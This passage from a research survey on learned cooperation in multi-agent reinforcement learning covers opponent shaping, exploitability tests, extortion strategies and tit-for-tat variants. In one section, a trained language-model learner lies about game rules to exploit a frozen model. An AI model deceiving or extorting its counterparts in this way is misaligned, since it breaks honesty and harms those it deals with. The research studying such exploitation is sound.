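Baumann and colleagues also found that the planner intervened less over time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it began by rewarding cooperation. Once the learners mostly cooperated, punishing the rare defections took less intervention, and the amount it handed out fell towards zero. Switching the planner off therefore removed a threat it rarely had to carry out, yet cooperation collapsed. A developer who saw the incentives nearly disappear could easily have concluded that the agents no longer needed them. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026), agents adjust how often they punish each other. The method accounts for this problem by counting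 punishment as effective when defection is already very rare, since it helps to maintain cooperation.

Each learner in this experiment had a single adjustable number that set its probability of cooperating, and no memory of earlier rounds, so neither could reciprocate. Agents with memory might keep cooperating in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if they had learned to punish defection while the incentives were in place. But effective incentives make defection rare, which leaves agents little opportunity to learn to punish it.

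As of October 2026, there seems to be no published test that removes the incentives from neural-network agents with memory and then lets them keep learning. Newer studies more often compare agents trained with and without a shaped reward. In *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026), for example, a bonus given only for mutual cooperation helped agents reach the better of two equilibria more often. Because that outcome was an equilibrium even without the bonus, Baumann and colleagues' Stag Hunt result suggests that it might last after the bonus is removed, but the comparison doesn't test this.

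Cooperation can also decline while the shaped reward is still in place. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) trained several kinds of agent in Harvest, including a baseline labelled IA, presumably for inequity aversion. The IA agents' total reward peaked quickly, then fell and settled well below the peak. By the end of training, they were stripping the map of apples. If developers had removed the shaping at that point, they could easily have blamed the removal for a decline that had already happened. A removal test therefore needs a comparison group that keeps the shaped reward for the same amount of further training.

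### When agents provide the incentives themselves

Agents can also reward or punish each other, but learning can then remove these incentives. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021) analyses a public goods game in which each agent can contribute, defect, or contribute and also punish defectors. Punishers give up some reward that ordinary contributors keep, although both benefit when defection becomes rarer. This is a second-order social dilemma, in which agents free-ride on others' punishment of defectors instead of on the public good.

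The paper calculated how simple learners would change their behaviour in this game and found that they ended up not cooperating, whatever their starting point. Agents that learn to punish early on do worse than those that leave punishment to others, so punishment dies out and the group returns to the original dilemma. As a remedy, the paper proposed making contributors and punishers more alike by converting the smaller group to the larger one's behaviour with a probability of 0.2. Some starting points then led to lasting cooperation. The rule is artificial, but the result supports the paper's conclusion that cooperation lasts only if other agents can't exploit those that provide the incentives.

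Hughes and colleagues' envy term avoids this problem by compensating the agent for the reward it loses by fining others. But the agent gets this compensation only in training, so if it kept learning from the game's own reward, it would face the second-order dilemma.

*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) describes two other rewards that led to cooperation. In 2019, Jaques and colleagues gave agents in Cleanup extra reward when their actions had a large effect on what others did next. Eccles and colleagues rewarded agents for matching how "nice" their co-players were. Whether the cooperation would last without these rewards appears to be untested.

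### Cooperation that depends on a learning partner

Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, changed the training update but not the game's payoffs. Their status-quo loss trains an agent partly on imagined play, in which both players repeat their last moves for one to ten more rounds.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates while the other defects gets nothing over five imagined rounds, so it quickly learns to defect too. Because exploitation doesn't last, the players in practice compare mutual cooperation, worth 15 over five rounds, with mutual defection, worth 5. Pairs trained this way learned to cooperate almost perfectly in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in the Coin Game, where each agent chose at every step between two ready-made policies,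 one cooperative and one selfish.

Badjatiya and colleagues then trained one of these agents in the Coin Game against a partner that always defected, and another against a partner that always cooperated. Both agents learned to defect every time. The status-quo loss was still active, but neither partner could respond to what the agent did. The agent could exploit the constant cooperator indefinitely, so imagining that the exploitation continued made defecting look even better, at 25 points over five rounds compared with 15 for cooperating.

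Badjatiya and colleagues present this as a strength, because the agent resists exploitation and can exploit others. But it also shows that the agent's cooperation depended on a partner that would stop cooperating when exploited. An agent with a guilt weight above 0.4 would have a reason to cooperate even with the constant cooperator, because its shaped reward changes the value of exploiting.

### Training with random reward sharing

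Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, varied the shaping from game to game so that agents could not rely on it. At the start of each game, the method divides the agents into random groups whose members share their rewards in random proportions. An agent alone in its group keeps only its own reward. Each agent receives a noisy reading of who shares with whom and a measure of how unreliable that reading is.

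The noise is meant to encourage reciprocity, because an agent that doesn't know whether its partner shares its reward has to judge from the partner's behaviour. Baker compares this to training an agent against a partner that always defects in half the games and plays tit-for-tat in the other half, which teaches the agent to follow its partner's lead.

Baker tested the agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with no sharing and no noise. Selfish learners had converged to constant defection, but agents trained with random sharing cooperated with copies of themselves. They defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated, so their cooperation was at least partly conditional. In a version with three players taking turns, agents could watch a stranger play others before first facing it in the last round. They defected more often against strangers that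 had defected.

Several ablations, experiments that each remove one ingredient of a method, showed what this result depended on. When both agents received identical noisy readings, they learned to always defect. When the readings differed but were equally unreliable for both agents, they learned to cooperate but often kept cooperating with a partner that always defected. Reciprocity never emerged when partners shared their rewards equally and knew this for certain. It was much more stable when 10% of the agents in training were older versions of the policy, which gave the others more varied partners.

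The mix mattered less in Harvest and Cleanup, where random sharing without any noise achieved total rewards comparable to those of earlier methods. Baker reports only group totals for these two games, so we can't tell whether the agents had learned to reciprocate or were simply generous.

The test without sharing was partly familiar to the agents from training. Two agents can only be grouped together or apart, and the method picks between these at random, so about half of the two-player training games had no sharing. The agents usually didn't know for certain which games these were. Baker also reports that agents generally did better without sharing when they were told that their information was unreliable, even though it was accurate. Some of their cooperation therefore seems to depend on doubt about whether their partner shares their reward.

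Baker tested frozen policies and reports no experiment in which the agents kept training only on games without sharing. With such training, they could learn that there was never any sharing and might then drift towards defection like the selfish learners. But if enough of them had learned to reciprocate, defecting might no longer increase an agent's reward. The fixed partners in these tests also never probed how much defection a reciprocating agent would tolerate.

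## Can a trained opponent exploit agents that reciprocate?

A learning opponent can search for an agent's weak points, which a partner that always defects can't do because it acts the same way whatever the agent does. To test an agent against a learning opponent, researchers freeze the agent's policy, train the opponent to earn as much as possible against it, and see whether the opponent ends up cooperating.

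### Measuring exploitability

In a zero-sum game, one number describes both the opponent's gain and the agent's loss, but in mixed-motive games the two can differ widely. In Trust-and-Split, for example, the selfishly trained agents gained less than 1 point per round by exploiting their summed-reward partners, who lost more than 32.

Exploitability in these games therefore needs two numbers. Let $V_1(\pi,\sigma)$ be the agent's score and $V_2(\pi,\sigma)$ the opponent's score when the agent follows the frozen policy $\pi$ and the opponent follows $\sigma$. If $C$ is the policy of always cooperating and $\sigma^*$ is the best response to $\pi$, then

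$$\text{gain} = V_2(\pi,\sigma^*) - V_2(\pi,C), \qquad \text{loss} = V_1(\pi,C) - V_1(\pi,\sigma^*)$$

The table applies this to the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Frozen policy | Opponent's best score | Opponent's score if it always cooperates | Opponent's gain | Policy's own loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always-cooperate | 50 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | 32 | 30 | 2 | 3 |
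| Always-defect | 10 | 0 | 10 | 40 |

The last row is misleading. Always-defect seems to lose 40 points only because it would have earned 50 against a constant cooperator, and an opponent that defects against it is just protecting itself. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) mostly avoid this problem by subtracting what tit-for-tat would earn against the same agent, which makes the three gains 20, 2 and 1. The formula with constant cooperation works well for agents that cooperate with cooperators, which are the ones that matter here.

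### When tit-for-tat leaves nothing to gain

Now suppose that the game has no known last round and that each later round counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. An opponent of tit-for-tat is only ever in one of two situations, because tit-for-tat is about to either cooperate or defect. Some best response always makes the same choice in the same situation, which leaves three plans to compare. The opponent can cooperate in every round, defect in every round, or alternate between defecting and cooperating. The discounted totals are

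$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma}, \qquad 5+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \frac{5}{1-\gamma^2}$$

| Opponent's plan | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 0.6$ | $\gamma = 2/3$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 6 | 7.5 | 9 | 30 |
| Always defect | 6 | 6.5 | 7 | 14 |
| Alternate | 6.7 | 7.8 | 9 | 26.3 |

Compared with always cooperating against tit-for-tat, an opponent that alternates gains 2 points when it defects and loses 3 in the next round, when it cooperates and tit-for-tat punishes it. Alternating is therefore no better than cooperating when $3\gamma \geq 2$, or $\gamma \geq 2/3$. In that range, no opponent can do better against tit-for-tat than by cooperating, however long it trains. At $\gamma = 0.6$, alternating does better than cooperating but constant defection does worse, so a test with only a constant defector and a cooperator would miss that tit-for-tat can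 be exploited.

This result fails at any value of $\gamma$ if the last round is known, because tit-for-tat can't punish a defection in that round, as in the ten-round game. An opponent facing a frozen tit-for-tat policy gains only by defecting in the last round, since the policy still punishes earlier defections. Cooperation unravels back to the first round only if both players can adapt. Many experiments use games of fixed length, so a small gain from defecting at the end is weak evidence that an agent reciprocates badly.

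### Looking a few learning steps ahead

Selfish learners seldom discover tit-for-tat on their own. In 2018, Foerster and colleagues introduced Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which can find it in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy parameters $\theta_1$ to increase $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$, treating its opponent's parameters $\theta_2$ as fixed. LOLA assumes that the opponent is about to take a learning step of its own, and increases

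$$V_1(\theta_1,\ \theta_2+\Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the opponent's step. Because $\Delta\theta_2$ depends on $\theta_1$, the agent takes account of how its own behaviour changes what the opponent learns. This is opponent shaping.

To see how it can lead to reciprocity, suppose the agent cooperates with probability $p$ after its opponent has cooperated and with probability $q$ after it has defected. If the opponent cooperates in one round, it gives up at most 2 points. In the next round, the agent is more likely to cooperate by $p-q$, and the agent's cooperation is worth at least 3 points to the opponent. Cooperating therefore pays the opponent whenever

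$$3\gamma(p-q) > 2$$

A learner that treats its opponent's moves as fixed lowers both $p$ and $q$. A LOLA agent can benefit from widening the gap between them, because a wider gap makes the opponent's next update favour cooperation. Tit-for-tat has the widest possible gap, with $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, and the condition then gives the same threshold of 2/3.

LOLA's results depend on how a network stores its policy, because small parameter changes of the same size can barely affect one network's behaviour but greatly alter another's. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) introduced POLA, which limits how much each step changes the probabilities of actions. This made it possible to train neural networks that reciprocate in the Coin Game.

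The POLA paper counted a pair of agents as having found tit-for-tat if they earned more than 80% of the best joint reward and each cooperated with probability below 0.65 after the other defected. This is a loose standard. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that cooperated 60% of the time after a defection would give a constant defector $0.6\times5+0.4\times1=3.4$ points per round, more than the 3 each agent earns from mutual cooperation.

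Both methods are also limited because they look only a few learning steps ahead. For example, an agent might punish the first two defections in a row, but give up after the third and cooperate from then on. An opponent that defects slightly more often would mostly be punished, and its next updates would lead it back to cooperation. An opponent that optimises for longer could discover that persistent defection earns more reward. LOLA and POLA don't look far enough ahead to account for this, so their training does little to correct this weakness in the agent.

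### Training against a best response

*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) replaced the few look-ahead steps with an opponent, called the detective, trained to approximate the best response to the agent. Before each move, the detective simulates how the agent would behave over the next few steps after each available action, and uses the results to choose. A change in the agent's policy therefore changes the detective's moves. The agent's update takes this into account, so the agent can learn to make cooperation the detective's best choice. The method also trains the agent in self-play to encourage cooperation with copies of itself.

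The main test was a Coin Game of 50 steps on a 3×3 grid. Aghajohari and colleagues compared three agents from their method with six POLA agents that they trained using POLA's original code. One of the opponents used Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move, it simulated many continuations against the agent's actual policy and picked the action that gave it the highest return. This approximates a best response, but it requires more access to the agent than an ordinary opponent would have.

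| | Best Response Shaping | POLA | Always-cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's return with a copy of itself | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Agent's return against always-defect | −0.11 | −0.03 | −0.31 |
| What tree search does against the agent | Cooperates | Gains by defecting | – |

The POLA agents did better than the new agents against the scripted defector, so a test with only that opponent would have favoured them. But tree search earned more by defecting against POLA than it could have by always cooperating, while it cooperated fully with the new agents.

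Games between the two kinds of agent suggest why testing with a scripted defector did not reveal the weakness. After any defection by its opponent, a POLA agent cooperated only 14% of the time, compared with 26% for the new agents. But POLA agents defected often, so many of these moves came when cooperation had already broken down. When an agent had just cooperated and its opponent defected, POLA agents retaliated in only 22 of 72 cases, a small sample, while the new agents retaliated in 798 of 950. A constant defector mostly tests how an agent behaves after cooperation has collapsed, whereas an opponent trained to exploit the agent can keep returning to situations where it often does not retaliate.

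The POLA average also combines results from two kinds of agent. Two of the six agents exploited constant cooperators and other POLA agents, but could not cooperate with copies of themselves. The other four were more cooperative, and tree search exploited them. Constant cooperation wasn't the best response to any of the six.

### Extortion

An agent can remove its opponent's incentive to defect and still be a poor partner. Aghajohari and colleagues found this when they removed self-play from their method. In a six-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the full method learned tit-for-tat, but agents trained without self-play learned to defect in the first round and then copy their partner's last move. With the payoffs used earlier, this policy would beat a constant cooperator 32 to 27 over ten rounds. Two copies of it would defect throughout and score 10 each.

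When Aghajohari and colleagues calculated the returns exactly instead of estimating them from sampled games, the agents learned a zero-determinant extortion strategy. William Press and Freeman Dyson described such strategies in 2012. The name comes from a determinant that the strategy sets to zero, which forces a fixed relationship between the players' average scores. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the relationship is

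$$s_1 - 1 = \chi\,(s_2 - 1)$$

where $s_1$ is the extorting agent's score per round, $s_2$ is its partner's, and 1 is the payoff for mutual defection. With $\chi = 3$, the agent gains three times as much as its partner from any improvement over mutual defection. One policy that achieves this cooperates with the following probabilities:

| Agent's last move | Partner's last move | Probability that the agent cooperates |
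| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 11/13 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 1/2 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 7/26 |
| Defect | Defect | 0 |

In the long run, a partner that always cooperates with this agent averages 1.91 points per round, while the agent averages 3.73. If the partner always defects, both average 1. The partner's best response is to cooperate fully, so its gain from defecting is zero and the agent counts as unexploitable. But the partner earns much less than the 3 points it would get from mutual cooperation, and two extortionists end up defecting against each other. A low exploitability score is therefore weak evidence of cooperation unless cooperative partners also score well with the agent and the agent scores well in self-play.

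Similarly, in the Coin Game, agents trained without self-play earned high returns against tree search, which had to cooperate a lot to get a little cooperation back. This happened because an agent trained only against a best-responding opponent learns to demand as much as that opponent will tolerate. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes agents that learned to extort opponents that adapt within a game.

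Self-play corrected this by adding a prosocial objective. Aghajohari and colleagues prove that, in a symmetric game, their self-play update is equivalent to training both players on the sum of their rewards. Training on summed rewards alone produces agents that are easy to exploit. In Best Response Shaping, the agent learns to retaliate by training against the detective, and learns to cooperate with a copy of itself through the summed reward.

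### The Advantage Alignment update

LOLA's computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) derives a form of opponent shaping that needs less computation. It assumes that the opponent acts to maximise its own return and is more likely to choose actions with a high expected return.

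The method uses advantages, which measure how much better or worse a player does after the moves in a given round than it would on average in the same situation. Write $A_t^1$ for the agent's advantage in round $t$ and $A_t^2$ for its opponent's. An ordinary policy-gradient learner makes its action more likely if $A_t^1$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment replaces $A_t^1$ with

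$$A_t^* = A_t^1 + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_k^1\right)A_t^2$$

where $\beta$ controls the strength of the extra term. The sum in brackets records how well things have gone for the agent so far, with recent rounds counting most. If they have gone well, the extra term reinforces actions that help the opponent. If they have gone badly, it reinforces actions that hurt the opponent.

For example, let $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose there has been one earlier round. Suppose also that cooperating in the current round has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 2 for its opponent. An ordinary learner would become less likely to cooperate, whatever happened in the earlier round. If the agent's advantage in the earlier round was 2, the extra term is $0.9\times0.9\times2\times2=3.24$ and the total is 2.24, so cooperation becomes more likely. If the earlier advantage was −2, the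 total is −4.24 and cooperation becomes less likely. The update pushes the agent towards conditional cooperation.

Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA's update has a similar form under certain conditions, and that the extra term vanishes when the players are at an equilibrium. This keeps a reciprocating pair stable, but it also means the term does not move a pair away from constant defection once they have settled on it. The agent needs its co-player's advantages during training, though not afterwards. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for games with more than two players, which adds one such term for each co-player.

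Duque and colleagues trained agents that played much like tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Coin Game, the agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with constant cooperators, and a constant defector could not exploit them. The team tested the frozen agents against a set of existing policies but didn't train new opponents against them. Such a test can miss a lot, as POLA's good score against always-defect shows.

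### Training opponents against language models

Piche and colleagues ran the missing test with language models in 2025, using Trust-and-Split, their coin-dividing game with private hands and messages. They first trained a Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct learner to maximize its own reward against a frozen copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. The learner began to exploit the larger model after about 50 training steps, and its lead grew with further training. They averaged the result over three seeds.

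The learner sometimes lied about the rules. When it held scissors and its opponent held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock, which would make the coins worth more to it. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and asked for fewer coins. In a recorded example, it spent its reasoning on arithmetic instead of checking whether the message was true. Training against GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning effort, produced similar exploitation after about 150 steps, but Piche and colleagues could afford only one seed. Both targets are 2025 models, and the experiment doesn't show how later models, or models using more reasoning effort, would fare.

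Piche and colleagues then trained new learners against frozen Qwen agents that they had trained with Advantage Alignment. On average over eight seeds, these learners found no way to exploit the aligned agents and learned to cooperate instead. The table shows the aligned agents' scores per round against partners that had not trained against them.

| Partner | Aligned agent's score | Partner's score |
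| --- | --- | --- |
| A copy of itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Summed-reward agent | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Selfishly trained agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The selfishly trained agent outscored the aligned agent by 3.8 points, but it earned 7.1 points fewer by defecting than the summed-reward agent did by cooperating. Against summed-reward agents, however, the same selfish agents had earned 50.6 points.

The aligned agents were not fully cooperative. They earned more than the summed-reward agents they played, and the gap was larger in a version of the game without messages, where the aligned agent scored 134 points and an unconditional cooperator scored 102.7. Partners that never retaliate give a reciprocating agent no incentive to cooperate, so training it on its own reward should produce some exploitation.

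Training was also unreliable. Two of the eight runs in Trust-and-Split ended with greedy agents. All eight together averaged 41.6 points in self-play. If the two greedy runs averaged 27.5, the score for constant greed, the other six must have averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50, and the overall average describes neither group well. Piche and colleagues traced the failed runs to a growing mismatch between the probabilities used to generate text and those used to update the model. In a test with another model, Olmo3 7B Instruct, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

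A learner's failure to find an exploit doesn't prove that none exists. For any opponent $\hat\sigma$ that training produces,

$$V_2(\pi,\hat\sigma) \leq V_2(\pi,\sigma^*)$$

so the gain it achieves is only a lower bound on the gain available to a true best response. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, we could compare every relevant plan against tit-for-tat. Trust-and-Split allows free-form messages and has far too many possible strategies for that. A larger model, more training or a learner that starts with different tactics might find something that the Qwen learners missed. Nor does the best response necessarily do the most damage, because an opponent may be able to hurt the agent more by accepting a lower score for itself.

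The failure is still informative, because the same kind of learner found exploits against GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reciprocity. The aligned agents played Trust-and-Split throughout training, whereas the frozen models' only information about the game came from their prompts. Some of the aligned agents' resistance might come from familiarity with the game, which would let them ignore false claims about the rules.

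### Replication and trained exploiters

The same research group in Montreal developed Best Response Shaping, Advantage Alignment and its language-model version, so independent replication matters. Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce the original Prisoner's Dilemma result for Advantage Alignment and failed in all six of their runs. They had to rebuild the method and try two sets of payoffs, because they found no released code for that experiment and the original paper didn't report its payoffs. Their reconstruction may be at fault, but the failures still weaken confidence in how easily the method transfers.

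Lee and colleagues instead trained a network to serve as the update rule, which changes an agent's policy after each match. They then froze this rule, trained an exploiter with access to the agent's current policy, added the exploiter to the training partners, and repeated the process six times. In matching pennies, this reduced exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144. But matching pennies is a zero-sum game, so players cannot both gain by cooperating, and the result is little evidence of whether cooperation became safer. In their Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, the extra training raised the agent's average score by only 0.02 points per round, well within the variation between seeds.

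The learned rule can also use opponent shaping to exploit a co-player. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, copies of the agent cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds. Against a naive learner, which follows its own reward and treats its opponent as fixed, the agent ended up cooperating only 16.4% of the time, while the learner cooperated 92.9% of the time. Over 50 matches, the agent averaged 3.96 points per round and the learner 0.90. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with the agent using its final policy from the start, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The learner's cooperation therefore depended on how the agent's policy changed over time.

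## What happens when a partner changes its policy during play?

Suppose an agent's partner has cooperated for fifty rounds and then defects. The partner may have made a mistake and be about to cooperate again. It may have switched to a new policy for good. Or it may be a learner that is gradually finding out how much defection the agent will tolerate. One move isn't enough to tell these cases apart, and each calls for a different response.

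If the partner defects by mistake, the agent does best to keep cooperating. If the partner switches to constant defection, the agent should quickly stop cooperating, but resume if the partner does. If the partner is learning, the agent's response also affects the partner's later behavior, because the partner uses it to estimate how much reward defection brings. An agent therefore has to detect a change, respond to it and find a way back to cooperation. These aims conflict, because an agent that waits for more evidence punishes fewer mistakes but loses more to a real defector.

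### Mistakes between reciprocating players

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate for as long as neither makes a mistake. In the table, player 1 defects by accident in round 3.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect (mistake) | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Player 2 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |

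Suppose two players each copy the other's last move, and one defects by mistake in round 3. They then take turns defecting. With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both finish ten rounds with 26 points instead of 30. Only another mistake can end the alternation, and it is equally likely to restore cooperation or to start mutual defection. If rare mistakes continue through a very long game, the players both cooperate in a quarter of the rounds, alternate in half and both defect in a quarter. Each then averages 2.25 points per round, however rare the mistakes are.

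Grim trigger is even more fragile, because a single mistake ends its cooperation permanently. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes maintaining cooperation with it as hopeless when mistakes are common.

Generous tit-for-tat recovers from mistakes by sometimes cooperating after a defection. If it does so with probability $q = 0.3$, a mistake leads to an average of about 2.3 retaliations before cooperation resumes. However, a constant defector earns 2.2 points per round against it instead of 1, and the generous player earns 0.7 instead of 1.

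If the agent is too generous, its partner does better by defecting. With these payoffs, the partner gains from cooperating only if $3\gamma(p-q) > 2$, where $p$ and $q$ are the agent's probabilities of cooperating after the partner has cooperated and after it has defected. Generous tit-for-tat has $p = 1$, so when the discount factor $\gamma$ is close to 1, $q$ must be below 1/3.

An agent can also wait for more evidence before it changes its policy. The method in *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* starts with a form of tit-for-tat and builds a model of its opponent. It switches to the best response to that model only if it has at least ten observations and the expected gain exceeds both twice the standard error of the agent's past payoffs and 5% of the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The method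 protects the agent from overreacting to noise but also leads it to exploit partners that never retaliate.

### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

The tit-for-tat agent that Lerer and Peysakhovich built for the Coin Game is called approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). It works as follows:

1. Before play, the agent gets a cooperative policy from training on summed rewards and a defecting one from selfish training.
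2. During play, the agent follows the cooperative policy. It compares each of its partner's actions with the action that the cooperative policy would have chosen.
3. If the two differ, the agent simulates the game many times from each action, with both players cooperating afterwards. The partner's average reward after the actual action, minus its average reward after the cooperative one, is its estimated gain.
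4. The agent adds this gain to a running total, called the debit, and keeps cooperating until the debit passes a threshold.
5. It then uses more simulations to find how many steps of defection, $k$, would cost the partner more than $\alpha$ times the debit, where $\alpha$ is greater than 1.
6. It follows the defecting policy for $k$ steps, resets the debit to zero and returns to cooperation.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a partner who defects alone gains 2 points over mutual cooperation. If $\alpha$ is 1.5, the punishment must reduce the partner's payoff by more than 3 points. Each round of mutual defection gives the partner 2 points less than mutual cooperation would, so the agent defects for two rounds.

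Ordinary tit-for-tat resumes cooperation only after its partner cooperates, but amTFT resumes it after each punishment regardless of what the partner did during the punishment. A constant defector can therefore exploit amTFT again after every punishment. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest increasing $\alpha$ each time to limit the loss.

They also tested a version of grim trigger that defected permanently after any action that differed from the one it predicted. Two copies averaged 2 points in the Coin Game, the same as two selfish agents. Cooperative players can take different routes to the same coin, and the grim agent treated these harmless differences as defection. amTFT can ignore such differences because it measures what the partner gains.

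This tolerance has limits because the method assumes that cooperative policies from different training runs work well together. If two agents had learned different conventions for taking turns, each could build up a debit against the other even though both were willing to share.

The table shows how much a partner scored in the Coin Game by cooperating or by playing selfishly against each kind of agent.

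| Agent | Cooperative partner's score | Selfish partner's score | Partner's gain from playing selfishly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure cooperator | 68 | 109 | 41 |
| amTFT | 65 | 32 | −33 |
| Selfish agent | −56 | 2 | 58 |

Of the three, only amTFT made cooperation the more profitable choice. Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a new selfish learner against a frozen amTFT agent. Unlike the learner that faced a pure cooperator, this one learned to cooperate, and both players earned more than they would have by playing selfishly. A clear, temporary punishment can therefore guide a gradually changing partner toward cooperation, at least when the partner starts from scratch.

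If one amTFT agent punishes another by mistake, the second agent detects that its partner is gaining by defecting and may punish it in return. The threshold prevents this when the estimated gain is small. Such false alarms may still help explain why two amTFT agents scored slightly less than two pure cooperators.

### Judging a partner by results

Running these simulations takes a lot of computation, and amTFT also needs to see its partner's actions. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, removed both requirements with an agent that looks only at its own rewards. It cooperates while its average reward so far is above a threshold

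$$T = (1-\alpha)\,\rho_{CC} + \alpha\,\rho_{CD}$$

where $\rho_{CC}$ is its average reward when both players cooperate, $\rho_{CD}$ is its average reward when it cooperates with a defector, and $\alpha$ now sets how lenient it is.

One agent was tested in a game called Fishery, in which two players fish on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish are worth 1 point. If a player leaves them alone, they swim to the other side and mature, and the partner can then catch them for 3 points. The tested agent cooperated with partners that cooperated and soon stopped cooperating with partners that caught everything.

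Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that in the long run the agent reaches full cooperation with a cooperator. They also proved that a partner who keeps the agent's average reward below the threshold can't earn more than it would from mutual defection. Both proofs assume a game in which average rewards converge to the same values wherever play starts.

A partner that changes partway through can do better for a while, because the agent averages over the whole game. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, with $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is 2.7. After 90 rounds of mutual cooperation, the agent's average is 3, and the partner can then defect for ten rounds before the average falls to 2.7. The longer the partner has cooperated, the longer it can defect before the average reaches the threshold. An average over recent rounds would react faster, but bad luck would also bring it down to the threshold more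 often.

In a second experiment, based on the video game Pong, the problem was bad luck. A player who scored gained 1 point and the other player lost 2, so the best joint plan was to hit the ball back and forth forever. In a risky version, the player who conceded had a 10% chance of losing 20 points and otherwise lost nothing, so the average loss was still 2. The table compares the two methods over games of fixed length. The first number in each cell is the agent's score against a selfish partner, relative to what two selfish agents get. The second is how much the partner gains by cooperating instead of playing selfishly.

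| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Risky Pong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pure cooperator | −18.4 and −12.3 | −23.6 and −12.8 |
| Agent that judges by results | −4.6 and 3.3 | −12.2 and −5.7 |
| amTFT | −5.2 and 2.6 | −3.1 and 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, judging by results alone worked as well as amTFT, which needs more computation. In the risky version, a defector could do a lot of harm before the agent's losses revealed it, so an opponent could gain by defecting. amTFT estimated the expected harm of each action and remained safe from defectors, but two copies of it scored −3.6, compared with −0.2 for two agents that judged by results.

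### Learning to reciprocate

Both methods use a hand-written rule to switch between two ready-made policies. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) instead trained agents to learn reciprocity while they played. Selfish learners, called innovators, trained alongside imitators, which received an extra reward for being as "nice" as the innovator.

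In one version, the researchers defined niceness by hand, for example as the amount of waste an agent had recently cleaned in Cleanup. In the other, a network learned to estimate how much each of the innovator's actions changed the imitator's expected future reward:

$$n(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the imitator's expected return after the innovator takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is its expected return before the action is known. An agent's niceness is the sum of $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ over its actions, with recent actions counting most. The imitator loses reward in proportion to the squared difference between its own niceness and the innovator's. In the Coin Game, the network gave an average value of −0.35 to taking the other player's coin and nearly 0 to taking one's own, so it had learned to distinguish the harmful action from the harmless one.

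In Cleanup and Harvest, groups of one innovator and four imitators earned more than groups of selfish learners. In one recorded Cleanup game, the innovator repeatedly went to clean waste and several imitators joined it. The innovator's reward depended only on its own apples and fines, so it had learned to clean because the others responded.

Eccles and colleagues also trained a network to predict agents' actions and used it to measure how strongly agents influenced each other. The innovator's influence on an imitator was 0.97 with the hand-written definition of niceness but only 0.35 with learned niceness, compared with 0.27 between selfish agents. Imitators with learned niceness therefore seem to have responded much less clearly to the innovator, even though the group's results in Cleanup were nearly as good.

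Cooperation also depended on the imitators staying. When the researchers copied a trained innovator several times and continued training the copies without imitators, cleaning and total reward quickly fell. In the Coin Game, neither version achieved the near-perfect cooperation of amTFT, which Eccles and colleagues attribute to amTFT's clearer responses. They argue that their method suits larger groups better, because agents may need to do different jobs and adjust how much they cooperate instead of choosing between two extremes.

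### Partners that switch without warning

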